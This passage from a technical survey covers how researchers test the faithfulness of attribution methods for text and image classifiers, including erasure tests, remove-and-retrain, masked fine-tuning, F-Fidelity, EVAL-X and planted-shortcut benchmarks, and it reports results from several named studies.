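BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and a language model trained on far more text might handle missing words better. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested this with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. One had extra training on the task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They treated an altered film-review snippet as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original snippets, so about 1% of ordinary snippets would also count. The ranges below cover three attribution methods, which selected the words to alter.

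| Change to the marked words | Off-distribution, task-trained | Off-distribution, general |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| No attention weight | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Mask placeholder | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| "Unknown word" placeholder | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–11% |

The problem was severe for the general version, which is closer to how most people now use language models. The low figures for the task-trained version are harder to interpret, because training a model to output labels may make its estimates of how probable a sentence is less accurate, which would make odd sentences harder to detect.

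Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose the remedy in the last row. An editing model rewrites the words that an attribution method marks, trying to reverse the prediction, and the best method is the one whose marks require the fewest changes. On the film-review snippets, reversing the prediction took changes to about 34% of the tokens on average with a simple gradient method, 45% with random marks and 46% with integrated gradients. The rewritten texts are fluent, but the test now measures where new evidence can reverse a prediction, which may differ from where the original evidence was.

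The choice of removal method still affects results in newer models. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. It kept the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would give away a label. It then compared each explanation with 50 random highlights of the same size. The win rate is the share of these that the explanation beat, so a worthless explanation should score about 50%.

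Comparing with random highlights of the same size deals with part of the confound. Both sets of texts are equally damaged, so the general effect of the damage should lower both scores alike. But the result can still depend on how the words are removed. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention weights had a win rate of 86% under deletion but 43% under replacement, while the gradient method stayed at about 83–84%. Attention therefore looked slightly better than gradients under deletion and much worse under replacement. Qwen's attention weights scored about 77% on the same task in both tests, and this agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

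Basu and Chakraborty set a 55% threshold for positive evidence. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching the removal method moved attention weights from one side of that threshold to the other. Under deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had win rates below 50%, although half of those were within five points of 50%. On e-SNLI, the win rates of the three models they checked were almost uncorrelated with agreement with human rationales.

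Advice about how to remove words does not carry over from one kind of model to another. The mask token was among the best choices for BERT, whose original training included it. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, without a mask token. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with mask-like placeholders in GPT-2's input, the win rate of its attention weights was about 13%, compared with 60% when the words were deleted.

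Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a particular kind of distortion in which missing features push a model towards one label. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on altered inputs (q) and on ordinary ones (p):

bias = Σ q × ln(q / p), summed over the labels.

If a film-review classifier calls 50% of ordinary reviews positive but 90% of reviews with missing words positive, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37. Erasure scores would then tend to understate the importance of words in positive reviews and overstate it in negative ones. If the classifier reacted to missing words without favouring either label, the bias would be 0.

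Their tests covered medical images, tables of patient data and two sets of medical exam questions, which they gave to Llama 3.1 with some words replaced by a placeholder. A simple linear correction to the model's output scores reduced the bias, often by as much as retraining the whole model did. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial. If so, much of the distortion is regular enough to predict, which is more encouraging than if the outputs depended on accidents of training. But their measure uses only totals, so a classifier that mislabelled as many altered reviews in one direction as in the other could have a bias of 0 and still give useless erasure scores.

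Other researchers have tried to make the removal of words less disruptive. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. They found that these tests favour methods that give high scores to everything. In a 100-word text, a method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80 words and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20, so the first may look better just because more of the text remains. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. This makes the comparison fairer, but each trial in their procedure still replaces the removed words with zero vectors, which is one of the more damaging removal methods for BERT. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even slight changes to the numbers representing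 a word can produce an off-distribution input, and proposes adding only a limited amount of noise.

Language models can also respond to text with words removed in ways that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural, or may answer from what it learned in training when the evidence has been removed. They suggest that an unchanged answer can count against the explanation. That inference is risky, because the model may have used the marked words when they were present and relied on its training only when they were missing, much as the rating-first program uses "wonderful" when there is no rating.

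The newest models in this literature write out their reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty also removed whole sentences of reasoning instead of words. They compared plain erasure scores with win rates for ten models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, on six tasks. On comprehensiveness, the two measures disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the plain score was favourable and the win rate was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions, the sentences marked as important had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%. Removing almost any sentences would have damaged the answer, so the high score was not evidence that the right ones had been marked.

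Some researchers respond by training the model further on inputs with words removed, so that such inputs resemble its training data. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle these inputs, but an auditor needs to know about the model people are using.

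## Retraining on inputs with features removed

A classifier trained only on complete texts may react to the gaps left by missing words as well as to the lost evidence. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training on texts with words removed. Some remove the parts that an attribution method ranks highest from every text in the dataset and train a new model on what is left, so each method under test needs its own models. Others train one model on texts with random words missing, then run ordinary erasure tests on it using any explanations they choose.

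### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues, who raised the worry that erasure confuses lost evidence with strange inputs, proposed training a new model for each method. They called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and designed it for images, where the parts are pixels:

1. Train a network on the original images. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set and the test set alike.
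2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a random ranking, for comparison.

Low accuracy is evidence for the method, because it means that the method found pixels the new networks needed. A method fails if removing the pixels it selects lowers accuracy no more than removing random ones.

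The new networks are trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so the test images are no longer unlike their training data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy with a random 90% of the pixels missing was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it, against 76.68% on clean images. Only about 13 of the 76 points lost without retraining came from the missing information.

Retraining also changed the result on their synthetic data, where erasure without retraining had made a backwards ranking of 16 numbers look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve uninformative numbers (75% of the total) had been removed, and fell only when removal of the four informative ones began.

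Hooker and colleagues then tested real attribution methods on three large image collections. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every collection and at every level of removal. They did no better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Without retraining, the three methods appeared to work.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which are more elaborate, did far better than random. Both compute a map of importance scores for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores across the copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did no better than random.

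A reversed version of the test, "keep and retrain", keeps the top-ranked pixels and blanks out the rest. It barely distinguished between the methods, perhaps because photographs contain so much repetition that a model can learn from almost any selection of pixels.

### A different model from the one explained

ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, trained after the attribution method has explained the original one. Suppose that nearly every review in a training set contains both a rating and adjectives that indicate the sentiment, and that the original classifier learned to use only the rating. A faithful method marks the ratings. ROAR deletes them everywhere and trains a new classifier, which learns from the adjectives and is almost as accurate as the original, so the faithful method scores little better than random marks. A method that wrongly marked the adjectives as well would score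 much better, because the new classifier would have almost nothing left to learn from.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, but argue that if accuracy falls when some inputs are missing, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable if networks of the same design, trained on the same task, tend to learn the same cues. But the fall in accuracy shows only that the data contained something useful that such a network could learn. It does not show that the original network had learned it, which is what an explanation is supposed to establish.

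In ROAR's own synthetic data, the original linear classifier used the twelve uninformative numbers to cancel a disturbance. A retrained classifier can cancel it with the four informative numbers alone, since they contain the same disturbance. ROAR correctly shows that the task does not require the twelve numbers, but an explanation that left them out would misdescribe the original classifier.

ROAR also measures accuracy against the correct labels, so it is little help in finding out why a classifier got a particular review wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness.

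### Redundant evidence and Recursive ROAR

Hooker and colleagues recognised the problem with the ratings and the adjectives. If accuracy does not fall, either the method marked the wrong parts or the remaining parts contain the same information. They hoped to distinguish these cases by removing more and more of the input, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant part is gone. This works only if the method ranks the redundant parts highly, but a faithful method need not do so if the model never used them.

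Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, proposed a fix called Recursive ROAR. They mask the top-ranked 10% of the words, retrain, and apply the attribution method to the new model. They then mask the next 10% by the new ranking, and so on until every word is masked. In the film-review example, the method marks the ratings first. The retrained classifier relies on the adjectives, so a faithful method marks those next, and accuracy finally falls once they are masked.

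They tried this on the 16-number data, using the weights of a linear classifier as the explanation. Under ordinary ROAR, accuracy fell more slowly than it would have under the ideal order of removal. Under Recursive ROAR, it fell at the same rate as under the ideal order.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, they compare two areas:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked).

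Suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% with every word masked. Masking 25%, 50% and 75% of the words at random lowers it to 85%, 75% and 65%, while masking the words the method selects lowers it to 70%, 60% and 55%. The area between the two curves is then 40, and the area between the random curve and the 50% baseline is 95, so the score is 40/95, or 42%. A score of 0 means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

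Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer on eight datasets. They did not compute attention scores for RoBERTa, which has many sets of attention weights and no agreed way to combine them. The table gives the scores for four of the datasets: SNLI's sentence pairs, full-length film reviews from IMDB, hospital records that may indicate diabetes, and bAbI-3, a set of artificial puzzles that each require information from three sentences to answer.

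| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No method was best in every test. Integrated gradients was worse than random on SNLI for one design and the best method there for the other. It requires about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and people often justify the extra computation on the grounds that it is more faithful, but it did clearly worse on several datasets. Attention, which many researchers had dismissed, was often among the best methods. Redundancy mattered most in the hospital records, which are long and repetitive, and the gradient method beat random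 there only in the recursive version.

Masking a tenth of the words at a time still leaves some redundancy. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, masking the top 10% by gradient (about 30 tokens) lowered accuracy to 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time with retraining after each, lowered it to 30%. Step size can therefore affect the score greatly, although Madsen and colleagues drew the same broad conclusions from both versions.

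Recursion deals with redundancy but moves the test further from the original model, since every ranking after the first step explains a model trained only for the test. Madsen and colleagues say that their procedure cannot evaluate the explanations of one particular trained model. It evaluates a method on a type of model and a task, and the spread over five training runs gives some idea of what to expect from any one model. This is useful to someone choosing an attribution method for a new project, but it cannot establish whether a particular applicant's refusal letter gives the real reasons.

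Masking can also reveal the label. Suppose a method ranks "bad" high in negative reviews but not in positive ones, where it appears in phrases like "not bad at all". Masking then removes "bad" from the negative reviews only, and a retrained classifier can learn that any review still containing it is positive. Accuracy may rise even though more words are missing, as it did slightly for RoBERTa on bAbI-3. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. This doesn't hold for the keep-and-retrain version, where high accuracy is the good result and a leak would make the method look more faithful than it is.

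On ImageNet, the three basic methods did worse than random marks, even though marks with no connection to the network should do about as well as random ones. Leaks may also explain this result. If the blanked-out pixels trace the outline of a bird, a new network can recognise the bird from that outline.

### Better scores without more information

Even when a method beats random by a wide margin, some of its lead may come from the shape of the regions it marks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) examines this by applying the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Anything computed from an explanation without using the model again cannot contain more information about the model than the explanation does. This applies to blurring a map of importance scores, so if blurring improves the ROAR score, the improvement cannot be due to added information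 about the model.

They prove that this can happen with an example small enough to work through by hand. Each input has two features, X₁ and X₂, which are independent coin flips (0 or 1), and the label is simply X₁. A third coin flip, Z, decides which feature the explanation presents as the important one. The attribution map is (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2, so anyone who sees the map knows Z. ROAR removes the feature with the higher score:

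- If Z = 1, it removes X₁. The retrained model can only guess, and its accuracy is 50%.
- If Z = 2, it removes X₂. The retrained model still has X₁, and its accuracy is 100%.

The average is 75%. Suppose we now replace each map (A₁, A₂) with (A₁ + A₂, A₁ + A₂ − 0.5). Both original maps add up to 3, so the new map is always (3, 2.5) and carries no information about Z, whereas the original carried one bit. But ROAR now removes X₁ every time, and accuracy falls to 50%, which gives the method a better score and a higher rank.

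The trick depends on luck or inside knowledge. A rule that always put X₂ first would be just as uninformative, but accuracy would be 100%, the worst possible score. The example proves that a better score can come with less information, but not that this is common. It also shows that if Z = 2 describes a model that relies on the useless feature, ROAR gives the accurate map the bad score.

To find out how often this happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred real attribution maps. They made 81 comparisons, using three image datasets, nine kinds of map (including some baselines that ignore the model) and three levels of removal. A Gaussian blur, which mixes each score with those of its neighbours, improved the ROAR result in 76 of them. Replacing each score with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. Some of the improvements were small, and the comparisons are not independent because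 they share datasets and networks. Still, nearly all the results improved, although neither operation can add information about the network.

A simpler experiment suggests why. Song and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained, and accuracy was still 62%. When they instead removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 5%. Neither choice of pixels depended on a model, but scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that look much like the missing ones, while a solid block can remove the whole bird. Without any blurring, the smoothness of a method's marks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed.

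This casts some doubt on the two methods that did best in the ImageNet experiment, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. The two may have done best because they found what the network used, or because removing compact regions lowers accuracy more, whatever the network uses. Comparing them with the removal of random compact regions, as well as random scattered pixels, would help to separate these possibilities.

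Other researchers had already noticed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label, and in 2022 they proposed a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias") that removes pixels in a way meant to reduce this leak. Blurring still improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, so the variant does not solve the problem of compact marks. Song and colleagues would keep both tests, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the marks next to the score and not ranking methods by the score alone.

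All of these experiments used images, and Song and colleagues warn that the bias may take a different form in text. Neighbouring words, unlike neighbouring pixels, are not near-copies. But a review often repeats its opinion within a sentence, so a method that marks whole phrases might gain a similar advantage over one that marks isolated words.

### Training one model on thinned texts

ROAR requires extra computation and leaves doubt about which model it describes because it retrains the model after the explanation. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance* proposes training the classifier on incomplete texts from the start, before anyone explains it. In this procedure, called Counterfactual Training, each text appears twice in its batch under the same label: once in full, and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. The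 erasure tests then examine the same classifier that people use, and researchers can test a single explanation of a single output.

Across six datasets, accuracy on full texts fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on texts with missing words was up to 22.9 points higher than after standard training.

Training on thinned texts changed the erasure scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues ran a random search, which tries many random highlights for a text and keeps whichever scores best. On BoolQ, the highlights it found had an average comprehensiveness of 0.558 for the standard classifiers and 0.316 for the ones trained on thinned texts. Comprehensiveness fell in the other datasets too. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the metric too easy to score well on, because a search can easily find a thinned text that pushes a standard classifier's confidence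 to 0 or 1.

The score may also have fallen because the new training changed what the classifier relies on. A classifier that must often label reviews from a tenth of their words cannot depend on the rating, which is usually missing, so it has to learn the adjectives as well. Deleting "7/10" from a full review then has little effect, because the classifier can still use the adjectives. If so, the standard classifier's higher score was accurate. Both effects could be at work, and the scores alone do not separate them.

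On SNLI, integrated gradients scored better on the newly trained classifiers than on the standard ones. Its comprehensiveness rose from 0.340 to 0.432, and its sufficiency, where lower is better, improved from 0.438 to 0.329. On BoolQ, random search scored higher than LIME on the standard classifiers (0.558 to 0.520) but lower on the newly trained ones (0.316 to 0.363), although both gaps are only a little larger than the margins of error. A comparison of explanation methods can therefore depend on the classifier's training, even when accuracy on ordinary text is almost the same.

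*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) developed the idea further with masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, the method picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replaces that share of the words with RoBERTa's mask token. The model is therefore trained on every degree of masking that an erasure test can produce, instead of a few fixed ones. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, but accuracy on full texts did not fall on any of 16 datasets. With the larger version of RoBERTa, training sometimes failed on two sets of artificial puzzles.

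They also checked whether the masked texts had become familiar to the classifiers, which earlier work had mostly assumed. When every word is masked, a classifier should do as well as always picking the most common label. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning did, but those with ordinary training did worse. A second check compares the model's internal activity on a masked test text with its usual activity on randomly masked ones. This matters because an explanation does not remove words at random, and might remove every word of praise from a review, which random masking rarely does. The statistical test found almost no sign that such texts were unusual for the classifiers with masked fine-tuning, although this does not prove that there is no difference.

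Madsen and colleagues then ran the recursive test on these classifiers without retraining them. They masked the top-ranked words, recomputed the ranking, and masked more. On SST-2's short film-review sentences, integrated gradients scored 45%. Leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time, scored 171%, and a search for the most damaging masking order scored 187%. Scores above 100% are possible because these two methods separate the words that support a label from those that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can make the model predict the opposite label, which lowers accuracy more than masking everything.

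The 2024 paper describes methods based on masking as the most faithful. Ju and colleagues' objection applies here, since the two best-scoring methods, leave-one-out and the search, do almost exactly what the test does, and the search looks directly for the best test result. Masked fine-tuning addresses the complaint that masking produces strange inputs, but it does not show that an explanation could only be about the effect of masking. The result supports the claim that, for these classifiers, leave-one-out and the search predict the effects of missing words much better than gradients do.

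### Training a copy for the test

For developers who don't want to change how the model itself is trained, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy on inputs with random parts removed and runs the erasure test on that copy. The same copy can be used for every explanation method. Because the parts are removed at random, the copy can't learn to predict the label from which parts are missing, as a network retrained under ROAR can when the pattern of removal reveals the label.

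F-Fidelity also limits how much the test removes. Suppose the copy was trained to handle texts with up to 10% of their words missing, and an explanation marks 40 words of a 100-word review. A full erasure test would delete all 40, but F-Fidelity deletes at most ten of them, chosen at random, and averages the results over different choices. This makes the test inputs more like the copy's training inputs. A drawback is that deleting ten words will change nothing if any one of the 40 is enough for the model's answer.

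To compare F-Fidelity with other tests, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations with a known order of quality. They took a reasonably good explanation and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. The table shows how well each test recovered that order by removing the marked parts. Signs are set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. SG-SQ is SmoothGrad-Squared, and Grad-CAM is a method that produces coarse, blurry maps.

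| Data and starting explanation | Plain erasure | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SG-SQ | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet images, SG-SQ | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet images, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 sentences, integrated gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 |

On images, F-Fidelity did clearly better, and ROAR twice ranked the noisier Grad-CAM maps above the cleaner ones. On text, plain erasure already recovered the order perfectly for an LSTM, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. This is an easy test, like the one that checked whether erasure scores could distinguish an attribution method from random numbers. Distinguishing integrated gradients from a noisy copy of itself is much easier than distinguishing it from LIME, so the success of plain erasure here is not evidence that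 missing words are harmless in harder comparisons.

### EVAL-X and the hidden label

EVAL-X also uses a separate network trained on randomly masked inputs, but it addresses a different failure. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied systems in which a selector picks parts of the input and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. When the two are trained together, the selector can learn to signal the label through its choice of parts. In one experiment, the selector could pass on only one pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit, so the selector had recognised the digit and signalled it through the pixel's position. A selector of words can likewise signal a label through the positions it highlights.

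Jethani and colleagues prove that such training naturally leads the system to encode the label in its choice of features when it must also select as few features as possible. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature for any input. A new network trained on the selected pixels learns the same code, so keep-and-retrain tests do not expose the leak.

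The same systems can leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In a medical example, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that doctors should judge a patient's risk from cardiac imaging, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to pass to the predictor, but omit the level itself. The predictor can then infer from the type of scan whether the level was normal, so its prediction depends on a test result that is missing from the explanation.

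EVAL-X breaks the code by training an evaluator on masks that have nothing to do with the input. Each feature stays visible with probability 1/2, and training maximises

the average of log q(y | visible part of x),

where q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label y. In the ideal case, the evaluator learns the true probability of each label given whatever is visible. The choice of pixel carried no information in its training, so it ignores the choice and uses only the pixel's value. Given one pixel, it can do little more than guess, and the gap between its accuracy and the system's 96% exposes the code.

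Practice falls short of the ideal case. In a 100-word text, masks of this kind usually leave between 40 and 60 words visible, and almost never as few as ten. A ten-word highlight is therefore still off-distribution for an evaluator trained on these masks. Drawing the masking rate from the whole range, as masked fine-tuning does, would reduce this problem.

Hsia and colleagues challenged EVAL-X more directly, with highlights that encode the predicted label and still pass. By their definition, an explanation encodes the prediction if its producer uses nothing about the model except the predicted label. Their simpler method counts how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews. If the classifier calls a review positive, the method highlights the words with the highest ratio of positive to negative occurrences, and if it calls the review negative, the words with the lowest. A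 reader with the word counts can always recover the predicted label from the highlights.

EVAL-X counted as detecting a code if the evaluator's accuracy on the highlights fell more than 10% below the classifier's own accuracy, which was 92.5% on Movie Reviews. With one highlighted word, the evaluator reached 61.5%, so EVAL-X clearly detected a code. The evaluator reached 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, so EVAL-X did not detect a code in either case.

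Their other recipe requires a copy of the evaluator. One searches the review for a single word that makes the evaluator give the desired label, and highlights that word. Without a copy, one can train four similar evaluators on the same public data and highlight words that push most of them toward the desired label. This was less reliable, but with 100 words the real evaluator's accuracy was 91.0%.

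The two recipes succeed for different reasons. The search exploits the evaluator's quirks, as an optimiser might with any fixed test. The word counts pick out real evidence. "Wonderful" does make a positive review more likely, so the evaluator should respond to it. EVAL-X still detects arbitrary codes, such as highlighting a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. It cannot detect when the highlighted words are good evidence for the label but were chosen without regard to what the classifier used.

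A human rationale fits that description, because annotators mark words that support a label and know nothing about the model. Under Hsia and colleagues' definition, a person who marks words this way for the predicted label is also encoding the prediction. Their highlights pass EVAL-X because the words are convincing evidence for the label, which is also why human rationales score well for agreement. Marking "wonderful, moving" would pass just as easily if the film-review classifier used only "7/10".

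EVAL-X could reflect the classifier more closely if its evaluator were trained to predict the classifier's outputs instead of the correct labels, which Jethani and colleagues' framework allows. Explanations would then have to account for the classifier's mistakes. But the evaluator would still learn which words occur with each output, including words that don't affect it. For example, if reviews rated 7/10 usually contain "wonderful", then "wonderful" predicts the output of a classifier that uses only the ratings.

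### Models already in use

A lender who has to justify past decisions needs explanations of the model that made them. ROAR and Recursive ROAR cannot test those explanations because they measure retrained models instead. At best, they give a reason to prefer one attribution method over another for that type of model, and the results on text suggest that this preference may not carry over even from one task to another.

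Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning can test explanations of the model in use, provided the developer trained it that way before release. For a small classifier, this training reduces accuracy so little that a developer who expects questions about individual decisions has good reason to do it. Applying the training after release creates a new model. If an auditor then finds that the explanations are faithful, the finding applies to the new model, which may have started to use the adjectives only because the auditor's training made ratings unreliable.

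F-Fidelity's copy has the same weakness in a milder form, since it starts from the original model's weights and changes them less than training from scratch would. If the copy and the original give the same outputs on ordinary texts, that is some reassurance but not enough. The word-first and rating-first programs agree on every review and still use different evidence, and fine-tuning on random gaps can push a model to use different evidence while keeping its answers. A better check would compare the two models on realistic edits that should not be unusual inputs for either. If changing "7/10" to "2/10" reverses the original's output but not the copy's, results from the copy do not apply to the original.

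Madsen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Recursive ROAR would be hard to apply to large language models because it requires training them repeatedly. Masked fine-tuning builds on models that were originally trained with a mask token, such as RoBERTa. Models that only predict the next word, including most current chatbots, have no such token, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be harder to train them to handle missing words.

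Instead of retraining, an auditor could give an instruction-following model the text with words removed and a note saying that some words have been redacted. People read redacted documents without much trouble, and the training text of a large model probably includes many of them. This method could be used on a model already in service, even without access to its weights. However, the note also changes the input, so the auditor would need to give the model the full text with and without the note, and check that the note alone doesn't change its answer.

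## Tasks with planted evidence

The film-review classifier is hard to test because nobody knows beforehand whether it relies on the adjectives or the rating. Researchers use erasure and retraining to try to find out afterwards. They can instead plant a cue in the training data and design the task so that a model can do well only by using it. A faithful attribution method should then mark that cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, considers this approach important because it shows what a model relies on, which a human rationale alone cannot do.

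Ratings are a realistic cue for planted evidence to imitate. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". They wanted to know which attribution methods would help a developer find such a shortcut.

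### Planting a shortcut

Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it that never occur in the data.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
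4. Run both models on a synthetic test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
5. Apply each attribution method to the first model to rank the tokens of every synthetic test text by importance.
6. Score each method by how close to the top of its rankings the planted tokens come.

They tried three types of shortcut, with "#0" and "#1" as the invented tokens.

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
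| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third invented token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and the label is 0 if "#0" comes first and 1 if "#1" comes first |

The two-token shortcuts imitate ratings in reviews, where a "3" means little unless "out of 10" follows it. For these shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also put single invented tokens into some of the real texts without changing the labels, so that one such token would not by itself mark a text as synthetic.

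Step 4 checks that the model trained with the shortcut is right nearly every time and that the model trained without it does no better than guessing. Both checks held for all nine combinations of three shortcuts and three datasets (short film-review sentences, full-length IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not). On the synthetic tests, the models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, and those trained without it scored 50%, so the ordinary words did not help predict the planted labels. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on real texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

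The main score is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. It is computed on the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. If a method ranks "#1" and "wonderful" highest in a review with an ordered pair, its precision is 0.5, because only "#1" was planted. The table gives the range over the three datasets. Each token's gradient is a list of numbers. The gradient norm measures the overall magnitude of those numbers, and gradient-times-input multiplies each one by the matching number in the token's representation and adds the products. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table shows one of the better versions for each model.

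| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
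| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient norm, which many researchers had considered too simple, scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine BERT tests but only about 0.5 in six of the nine LSTM tests. Gradient-times-input did better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method that reliably found one token could still fail to find two. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient-times-input found the single token every time, but its precision on the token-in-context test was 0.35.

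Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of a token's gradient instead of its norm lets positive and negative values cancel, and on BERT this lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Another team working at the same time used the mean and found planted single tokens only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the use of the mean.

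A second score, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one must read, on average, to find every planted token. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, the norm and the mean had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60). But one had to read 13 tokens on average with the norm and 21 with the mean, a difference that a developer reading a heat map would notice.

### Making the original cues useless

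Even when a planted cue predicts the label perfectly, a model may rely on the original evidence if that predicts the label too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier set of dog and bird pictures, where the background always matched the animal. A model they trained on these pictures was highly accurate given the background alone, the animal alone, or both, although the dataset's creators had said that a correct explanation should mark only the background.

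Their solution is label reassignment. Before planting anything, they go through a two-label dataset and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. No classifier that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.8, a classifier that judges every film review perfectly by its adjectives will match only 80% of the new labels. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the adjectives don't help predict them. The experimenter then plants a cue that matches the new labels, perhaps by adding "7/10" to reviews now labelled positive and "2/10" to the rest. A classifier whose accuracy is well above r must be using the cue. On a small test set a classifier could exceed r by luck, but the chance of guessing 97% of 1,000 random labels correctly is practically zero.

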